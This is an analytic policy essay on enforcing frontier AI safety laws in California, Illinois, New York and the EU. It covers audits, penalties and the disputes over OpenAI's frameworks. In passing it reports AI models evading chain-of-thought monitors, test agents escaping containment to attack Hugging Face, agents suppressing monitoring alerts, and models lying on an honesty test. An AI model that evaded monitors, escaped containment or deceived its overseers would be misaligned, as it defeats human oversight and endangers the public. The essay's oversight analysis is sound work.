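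The European Commission has adopted a regulation on these evaluations. It covers how providers must grant access and how the Commission selects experts, and it entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would have let the Commission require access to model weights and the computers hosting the model. With such access, evaluators can examine a model without its filters and check the developer's claims about its underlying abilities.

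SB 53 and the Illinois act give state officials no comparable power. Officials can test the public version of a model like any other customer, or try to subpoena the developer's results. The Massachusetts proposal would have independent evaluators assess the models' risks.

A new test can show that a report was wrong without showing that the developer knew it. The evaluators may have better methods, or the developer may have changed the model since release. To support a charge of making a misleading statement under the state laws, the enforcer would still need records of what the company knew. The test is more useful for deciding whether customers are in danger now, which the company's old records can't show.

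Evaluation also requires staff, who are scarce. Virkkunen said that advanced models are becoming harder to assess, and that assessing them takes expertise and time. The AI Office can't examine every release this closely, so it should reserve full evaluations for models with serious incidents, credible complaints or unexplained gaps in their reports.

### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois adds a regular check that doesn't depend on a complaint. The audit proceeds as follows:

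1. A large frontier developer becomes subject to audits on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. If its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it qualifies on January 1, 2029, and the audit duty begins on April 1.
2. Each year, the developer hires an outside auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the results.
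3. The developer gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
4. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's main section, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and false statements. It describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls.
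5. The auditor also lists its staff, methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.
6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General.

The auditor can compare a transparency report with the test logs behind it, which a watchdog can't do. The main section forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should treat hiding a bad result as a material deviation, even if the report covers every required subject.

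However, the audit doesn't directly cover incident reporting, because the statute limits it to "the requirements of this Section" and incident reporting is in a different section. The National Law Review nevertheless describes the audit as assessing compliance with the whole act. An auditor might still discover an unreported incident, since the company must follow its safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents. Illinois should extend the audit to incident reports anyway, because outsiders are least likely to notice when one of those is missing.

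The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer that hires its auditor in December 2028 might not receive the report until well into 2029, and the 30-day publication period starts only then. The developer could also keep a critical report in draft by arguing about the wording. A fixed date each year for the final report would prevent both delays.

State officials also see less than the auditor does. If the agency or the Attorney General asks for the audit report, the developer may redact it on the same grounds as its other published documents. The developer must keep the unredacted version while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, but officials would need a reason to seek it, as they would with a redacted transparency report.

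### What California's auditor laws add

Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. Neither bill adds an audit requirement to SB 53.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to set application requirements and criteria by January 1, 2028. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also create procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example if an auditor misrepresents facts or fails to keep adequate records.

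Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, and the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. They may still want to, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer could use a favourable audit to show that it took care, but a victim could also use an unfavourable one against it.

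According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 uses "covered AI audit" to mean an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

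AB 1405 also bars auditors from taking on work if a financial, business or employment relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit. An earlier version would have banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the enacted version mentions only a ban during the audit. Without a waiting period, an auditor could sign a favourable report and immediately start negotiating for a job at the company.

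Together, the laws should make it easier to find a qualified auditor and to punish a dishonest one. They may help Illinois more than California at first, since Illinois will require audits and California won't. But Illinois's audits begin the day California's criteria for designation are due, and a year before the registry has to open. The first Illinois auditors will probably start work before either system can help anyone choose them.

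### When the developer pays its auditor

Illinois bans tying an auditor's fee to the results, and SB 813 applies the same ban to designated organisations. This prevents an explicit bonus for a favourable report, but a developer under the Illinois law still decides whom to hire the following year. An auditor writing a critical report knows that it could lose the client, which would cut its income by a third if it had three equally large clients.

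Publication offers some protection, because the lead auditor signs the report, the public can read its methods, and a developer that replaces its auditor right after a bad result may attract suspicion. Companies in the United States also choose and pay their financial auditors, but a public board has inspected those auditors' work since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. An AI auditor's reputation will suffer only if someone discovers that its report was wrong, and the redactions make that less likely.

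#### A trial with pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a different way of paying auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Certain industrial plants had to hire outside auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under a new system, which made four changes:

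- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff measured pollution again at a random sample of the audited sites.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine airborne dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mostly from the dirtiest plants.

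In the Illinois audit, as in Gujarat's old system, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that this arrangement can corrupt even a simple measurement. An auditor of an AI developer has more room for favourable judgment than a technician taking readings from a chimney, because honest auditors can disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with a vaguely worded framework.

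That difference also makes the remedy harder to copy. A second team can repeat a dust measurement in a day and show that the first auditor was wrong, but repeating an AI audit may take weeks and produce only a difference of opinion. Randomly assigning auditors is harder too, because a state will have far fewer developers and qualified auditors than Gujarat had plants and auditors. The researchers also made several changes at once, so the main result can't show how well any one of them would work alone.

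The 80% figure is therefore a poor forecast for AI audits, but Illinois could still adopt central payment and spot checks. It already charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of running the act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. The state emergency agency could choose each auditor from a list of qualified candidates and let developers object to any with a real conflict of interest or poor security. A second auditor could recheck a few factual findings in each report, such as whether a promised test was run before release and whether the published result matches the log.

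## Deciding whether a release broke the law

An enforcer that has the report, the safety framework and some internal records must still decide whether they show a violation. SB 53 makes this harder because the company accused of breaking a rule often wrote that rule. By late November 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on an alleged breach of the act. The best test cases so far are two sets of allegations by the Midas Project and a lawsuit by the state, all against OpenAI and all unproven.

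### Five steps

1. Identify the duty. SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden misleading statement or fails to follow its own framework. One release can raise several of these.
2. Find the promise. The enforcer takes the version of the framework in force at the time and reads its exact words, including any conditions and any discretion the company kept.
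3. Compare the promise with what the company published and what it did. Even a truthful report doesn't excuse skipping a promised test.
4. Hear the defence. The company may argue that the promise didn't apply, that it meant something else, or that the company kept it in another way. The good-faith defence for statements doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.
5. Count the violations. SB 53 caps the penalty per violation but doesn't define a violation, so the same omission in three reports could count once or three times.

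None of these steps requires the enforcer to decide whether the model was too dangerous to release.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. High is the lower of two danger levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), below Critical. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model had reached High but couldn't rule it out.

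The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards that the framework requires at that level. These safeguards protect against harmful actions by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

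The duty in question is to follow the framework, and Nolan treats the Preparedness Framework as the one that bound OpenAI under SB 53. Nolan reports no objection from the company on that point. The disputed safeguards concern large-scale use of the model inside OpenAI, so the alleged breach would have been the same even if the company had never sold the model. An enforcer should therefore ask for records of internal use as well as the release file. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it ran a large-scale monitoring system over its internal use of Codex, so it would find it hard to argue that this use was small.

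The table sets the relevant passages side by side.

| Passage | What it provides | Whose reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, safeguards for High cyber capability | Safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Preparedness Framework, risks of High cyber capability | A model that could bypass OpenAI's controls is a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
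| Preparedness Framework, entry on long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Either |
| System card, February 2026 | The wording is "ambiguous", and OpenAI meant the safeguards to apply only when both capabilities are present | OpenAI's, but written for the release in dispute |

OpenAI's reading has some support. Under the framework, the company is supposed to identify how a risk could arise and then choose safeguards against it. The only misalignment risk the framework lists for High cyber capability involves long-range autonomy. If a model lacks that autonomy, the safeguards would address a danger the framework doesn't describe.

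The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. OpenAI attached conditions to the safeguards, requiring some for external deployment and others for large-scale internal deployment, and could have added a condition about autonomy there. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that the company should document a lack of autonomy in its safeguards report and can't use it as a reason to skip the report.

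Outside readers have mostly agreed with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the Midas Project's tracking, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. An April 2025 LessWrong forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is better evidence because it predates the dispute. It listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as a consequence of High cyber capability, but added "probably", so there was some doubt about the rule before OpenAI had anything to gain from it.

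A court would have to decide whether to read unclear wording in a safety framework against the developer. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but they hesitate to punish someone who had no fair warning of what a rule required. A safety framework is neither an ordinary contract nor a statute. Reading it against the developer seems fairer, because OpenAI chose the words and SB 53 would have let it change them before the launch. OpenAI instead explained its "intended meaning" in the system card and promised to clarify the framework later.

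#### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even on its own reading, OpenAI complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests showed this and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed it. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability.

The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. But OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks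 autonomously.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy even though it had no test that could rule that out. The company might answer that its framework requires caution only for the categories it formally tracks, which don't include long-range autonomy. That is a fair point about the text, but the company is still relying on its weakest measurement to avoid a safeguard.

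If the safeguards were required, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had them. It wrote in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, meaning that it didn't stop harmful actions as they happened. It also wrote that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. These disclosures would help OpenAI against a separate charge of misleading the public. The card's introduction refers to "activating the associated safeguards", which could mislead someone who read no further, but a later section discloses the gap.

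The Attorney General would therefore have a reasonable case for a violation based on failure to follow the framework, and a weak case for a second based on the system card. His office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and no public case under SB 53 appears to have followed.

### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its safety framework under SB 53. The document divides serious risks into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability in every category except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets out no tiers.

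In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by omitting these tiers when it released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that the system cards don't mention the tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the Governance Framework explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. This reply doesn't explain why the tiers are missing.

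#### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI committed to less in the document than Forlini says. According to Forlini, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier in every category and taking different mitigations at each tier. But OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and the tables describe each tier without attaching any mitigation to it. In the section on reporting, OpenAI promises to document the results of its assessments and publish "details" of them when a model launches, but doesn't mention tiers.

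An enforcer who relied only on a promise to publish tiers would therefore have a weak case. SB 53 provides a stronger argument, because it requires a transparency report to summarise the results of the catastrophic risk assessments made under the framework. Under OpenAI's framework, models are tested before deployment to help determine whether they have reached a new tier. If OpenAI ran these tests for loss of control, it had results to summarise. If it didn't, it may have departed from its framework, unless a qualification such as "where appropriate" excuses it.

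The allegation is stronger for some categories than for others:

| Category | Closest rating under the Preparedness Framework | Strength of the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High and Critical, defined almost exactly like Tiers 2 and 3 | Weak, because readers can convert one rating into the other |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High and Critical for biological and chemical weapons, also defined like Tiers 2 and 3 | Weak for biological and chemical weapons |
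| Harmful manipulation | None | Very weak, because OpenAI set no tiers and California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover manipulation as such |
| Loss of control | No single equivalent | Strongest |

For example, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyber risk, so readers effectively know that the model is in Tier 3. They have no similar rating to go by for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement, which is part of that risk, but it treats long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards only as research topics.

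#### What OpenAI published about loss of control

OpenAI did publish relevant findings in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that models of this class could evade monitoring of their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out while working on a task. This was largely in tests that instructed the models to do so. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

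Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that has broadly the same impact as an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by chain-of-thought monitoring. The tier depends on what a model can do, so tests that instruct it to misbehave are relevant. But the published findings don't establish whether Astra evades the monitors *reliably*, and readers can't tell which tier OpenAI would choose. If OpenAI stated a tier, readers could see how it weighed the evidence.

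OpenAI's best defence is that the act requires a summary of results but prescribes no format. A paragraph on how a model evaded its monitors is arguably more informative than the label "Tier 2". A court might accept this, but it should also check whether the published findings cover everything else OpenAI promised to assess in its framework.

The Midas Project counts one violation per release, or three in total. If the preview and the July release were the same model, there may be only two, because SB 53 requires a report for each new or substantially modified model. Counting every missing tier in the three categories that have tiers would give nine. OpenAI could argue for one, since it seems to have made a single decision not to publish tiers. Counting by report makes the most sense because the law requires reports. Counting by missing tier would punish a company for dividing its assessment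 into more categories.

### The state's lawsuit

Only one of the three disputes has reached court. It concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing internally. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

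The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

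California probably chose to sue under the Unfair Competition Law partly because of SB 53's limits. The state had already concluded that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and to prove that OpenAI breached its framework, it would also have to deal with that document's many qualifications. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can rely on anything misleading that OpenAI told the public about its safety practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, besides a fine, Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

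#### The allegations and OpenAI's answer

An enforcer can apply the same steps here, using OpenAI's public statements in place of a framework. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI actually removed safeguards from experimental models and "ignored or missed signs" for weeks that its agents had escaped. It allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it. The state also accuses OpenAI of violating its own internal policies. If the state can prove that, it will have shown the kind of failure SB 53 was meant to punish, whichever law it sues under.

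The complaint says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though this is the state's description of the admission. The number means little unless we know how many tests OpenAI ran and what happened in each case. Under SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, OpenAI may not have had to report any of these cases.

The state also alleges that OpenAI resisted the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, investigators lacked the internal records they needed to compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct. A company may have legitimate objections to a broad subpoena, but a court should decide which records it can withhold. The lawsuit also lets the state seek the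 internal records through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office.

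Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is common. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. It wouldn't help against the charge that OpenAI misled people, because a company that describes its testing as secure is responsible for that statement whatever its rivals do.

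The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself had called the attack a "warning shot". The state also uses the company's later disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts. Using such admissions is fair, but it could lead other developers to publish less. An enforcer can reduce that risk by seeking smaller penalties from companies that disclose a failure promptly.

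A week after the filing, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on November 23. By then, it appears that the court had not ruled and OpenAI had not formally answered the suit in court.

### Why vague promises are safer

A company that writes its own rules and can be fined for breaking them has a reason to promise little. OpenAI's two frameworks show how much the wording matters, because they define the most dangerous level of cyber capability in almost the same words but commit the company to different things.

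| | Preparedness Framework, Critical | Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack | The same |
| Consequence | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None attached to the tier; mitigations "as appropriate", and no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
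| What an enforcer must prove | The model reached the level and development continued without those safeguards | OpenAI's judgment of what was appropriate or acceptable departed from the framework |

To show a violation of the Preparedness Framework, an enforcer would need test results and a record of when training continued. For the Governance Framework, it would need to challenge OpenAI's judgment, and the company could defend almost any sincere decision.

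This difference already matters. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached the Critical level. Calvin asked whether OpenAI planned to have Critical-level safeguards before going further. But by July, OpenAI had designated the Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so continuing development might have broken the Preparedness Framework without breaking the act. The Governance Framework also has no equally specific version of the sentence behind the February dispute, which required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

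Anthropic also has a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. If she is right, two leading developers have put their more specific commitments in a different document from their legal ones.

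The companies may have other reasons for keeping two documents. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework goes beyond current legal requirements in places and may use different definitions of catastrophic risk. A company might stop publishing ambitious goals if every one became enforceable. These reasons are sensible, but they don't explain why the legal document should leave out what the company will do when a model reaches its highest tier.

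#### What happened to precise promises

Precise promises are easier to check than vague ones, and more embarrassing to break. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and that xAI argued the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could compare that rate with the limit, which would have been impossible if xAI had promised only to "consider honesty before deployment".

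Google's commitment was less definite. Its framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had conducted further safety tests. The increase looks material, but a lawyer could dispute how much one reasoning test shows about dangerous capabilities. There would have been less room for dispute if the framework had set a threshold in percentage points on a named test.

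The drawback of an exact threshold is that a company can aim for it. A later xAI model scored 49% on MASK, just inside the limit. That may have been a real improvement, or xAI may have tuned the model for the test. A good framework would pair a numerical threshold with a duty to investigate other signs of the same danger.

#### Making frameworks enforceable

SB 53 provides some protection against empty frameworks. A framework must cover safeguards as well as capability thresholds, a subject that a California State Assembly committee added. An enforcer could argue that a document that never connects the two isn't a proper framework, so publishing it doesn't satisfy the act. This argument should be easier to make in New York, which requires a framework to describe each subject "in detail."

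Gallagher would go further and have an independent body write the standards, as an accounting board does for companies' financial reports. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength. His concern is a good reason to be cautious about fixed technical limits, but a legislature can require clear promises from developers without setting the limits itself.

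The law could require a developer to state, for each threshold, what it will do when a model reaches that threshold, who will make the decision and what record they will keep. If the developer keeps discretion, it should have to write down its reasons before the release. Courts should read unclear wording against the developer, which would make vagueness less useful as a defence. A developer could respond by setting its thresholds so high that no model ever reached them, so the law would also need a few minimum commitments, such as testing for each catastrophic risk before release and publishing the results.

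## Setting penalties that outweigh the gain from a breach

A large frontier developer that releases a model in California without a transparency report risks a fine of up to $1 million. If launching early is worth $50 million to the company, the fine won't persuade it to wait, even if punishment is certain. A legislature that wants to deter breaches therefore has to consider both how much the developer gains and how likely it is to escape punishment when setting the fine. It also has to define what counts as one violation, because the way violations are counted can change the total fine far more than the amount per violation does.

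### The amounts

SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets the same maximum penalty for each breach by a large frontier developer. New York and Illinois use that maximum for a first violation and triple it for later ones. The last row of the table covers the consumer law under which California is suing OpenAI.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Conditions and additions |
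|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Amount depends on severity |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Amount depends on severity; a missing or false disclosure statement costs another $1,000 a day |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as New York | Same as New York; also covers failure to have the yearly audit |
| European Union, AI Act | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Provider must have acted intentionally or negligently |
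| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices |

The Illinois details come from a version of the General Assembly's *SB0315* that predates the signed act, but the National Law Review gives the same amounts for the final law.

The maximum penalties in California and New York were once ten times higher. California's legislature cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, one of several concessions to the bill's opponents, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the lower penalties "modest" and reported that Governor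 Hochul had pressed for them.

The maximum European fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with the company once turnover passes €500 million. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains that turnover is counted across the whole corporate group. A provider with €50 million in turnover could still face a fine of €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The state laws exempt developers of that size from their penalties.

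Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the same ceiling applies to a provider that gives misleading answers to an information request or refuses access for an evaluation. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

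### What counts as one violation

Suppose a large frontier developer publishes its transparency report 30 days after releasing a model in California. The report should have contained eleven items: seven basic facts and four summaries. The maximum fine depends on the unit:

| Unit | Violations | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Each model | 1 | $1 million |
| Each missing item | 11 | $11 million |
| Each day | 30 | $30 million |
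| Each missing item on each day | 330 | $330 million |

SB 53's wording supports the lowest figure. The act penalises a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", which suggests one violation per document, however many items are missing. A daily count would be especially hard to defend in New York and Illinois, because their legislatures set a daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement but not for a missing report.

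The New York and Illinois acts also leave unclear whether a violation is "subsequent" whenever it follows another violation or only when it follows an earlier judgment. If one release involves three violations, the maximum total fine is $7 million under the first reading and $3 million under the second. From 2027, a developer that publishes no report could owe a fine in all three states, but the total for a first violation in each would be at most $3 million.

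Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a small penalty per violation can add up to a very large fine. The state accused Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon of misrepresenting the risks of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* records that the trial court found 153,351 violations of that law and 121,844 of the state's False Advertising Law. At $1,250 each, half the maximum, the total was nearly $344 million. According to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Seeks SCOTUS Review of $302 Million Fine in Pelvic Mesh Case* (2022), the court counted written and spoken marketing communications as violations. An appeal reduced the fine to $302 million.

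Johnson & Johnson objected that the threat of such large total penalties forces companies to settle and discourages lawful speech. The *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, reports California's reply that the amount per violation was only $1,250. That reply is weak because the company had to pay the total.

How the court counts violations will matter just as much in the OpenAI case. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. If it counted one misleading statement as a separate violation for each of a million customers who received it, a single defendant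 could owe $2.5 billion. The pelvic mesh case offers limited guidance, because a company writes a safety page on its website once and any number of people may read it.

A reporting law should avoid this uncertainty by defining what counts as one violation. It could count one violation per report and add a separate daily fine if the legislature wants the total to grow until the developer publishes.

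### The condition for deterrence

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let G be the developer's gain from a breach, p the probability that it has to pay a penalty, and F the size of the penalty. On average, a developer that breaks the law expects to pay p × F. The breach is unprofitable only if

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G / p.

If one breach in three leads to a fine, for example, the fine must be more than three times the gain.

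Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework to run a biological test that would delay its launch by 25 days. Each day of delay would cost it $2 million in profit, so skipping the test gains it $50 million. If the probability of a penalty is 0.3, the penalty must exceed $50 million / 0.3, or about $167 million, to deter the breach. These figures are illustrative.

Suppose a developer gains $50 million from a breach and has a 30% chance of being fined. With a $1 million cap, the expected penalty is $300,000, so the developer comes out $49.7 million ahead on average. Better detection wouldn't change its decision, because it would still profit if the fine were certain. For the expected penalty to match the gain, fines would have to total about $167 million. California would need to prove 167 violations at the $1 million maximum, and New York would need to prove 57, with the first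 fined at $1 million and the rest at $3 million each.

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European ceiling is $600 million. A fine of that size gives an expected penalty of $180 million, which is easily enough to deter a breach. However, the Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, and a fine below about 28% of it would be too small in this example. Even the maximum would fail to deter a company with a turnover below about $5.6 billion.

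A court can also order a company to give up its profits from a breach, as California is asking in the OpenAI case. This lowers the fine needed for deterrence. A developer that loses its case then pays G as well as F, so the condition becomes p × (G + F) > G. In the example, F must exceed about $117 million instead of $167 million. Recovering the profits alone would not deter a breach, because the developer would keep them in the 70% of cases where it escaped a penalty.

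Slow litigation weakens a fine's deterrent effect. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the company was still contesting the fine in November 2022. If a developer expects to pay six years after the breach and discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $167 million fine is equivalent to paying only about $94 million on launch day. The fine would have to be about $295 million to deter the developer as much as an immediate fine of $167 million.

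The probability of a penalty depends heavily on each state's Attorney General. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private parties can't sue over these breaches of SB 53, although employees can sue over retaliation. If the Attorney General is busy with other cases, the probability falls for every developer at once. The Illinois bill would pay penalties into a fund connected with the Attorney General's office, which might finance more enforcement but could also tempt the office to pursue the most lucrative cases.

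### How the deadline changes the gain

Most of the gain in the example comes from avoiding a delay, so the gain depends on what the developer must finish before launch. If the law required a report 30 days before release and the developer had nothing else to do in that time, ignoring the rule would gain it $60 million in earlier sales. But the three states accept a report on launch day, so a developer that has finished its tests and doesn't report avoids only the work of writing the report and any harm to its business from publishing the results.

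The table applies Becker's condition to three breaches under the same-day rule. The values are again assumptions, and the probability is lower for breaches that are harder to detect.

| Breach | Gain | Probability of a penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an unremarkable report late | $1 million | 0.9 | $1.1 million |
| Skipping a promised test to launch 25 days early | $50 million | 0.3 | $167 million |
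| Hiding a test result that would drive customers away | $50 million | 0.1 | $500 million |

The $1 million cap on fines in California's SB 53 is almost high enough to deter a late report, but it is hundreds of times too low to deter a company from hiding a result. The law scales fines with the severity of the breach, but the Attorney General can't seek more than the cap even when the breach is serious. A better law would keep a low cap for late reports and set a much higher one for false statements and skipped safety tests.

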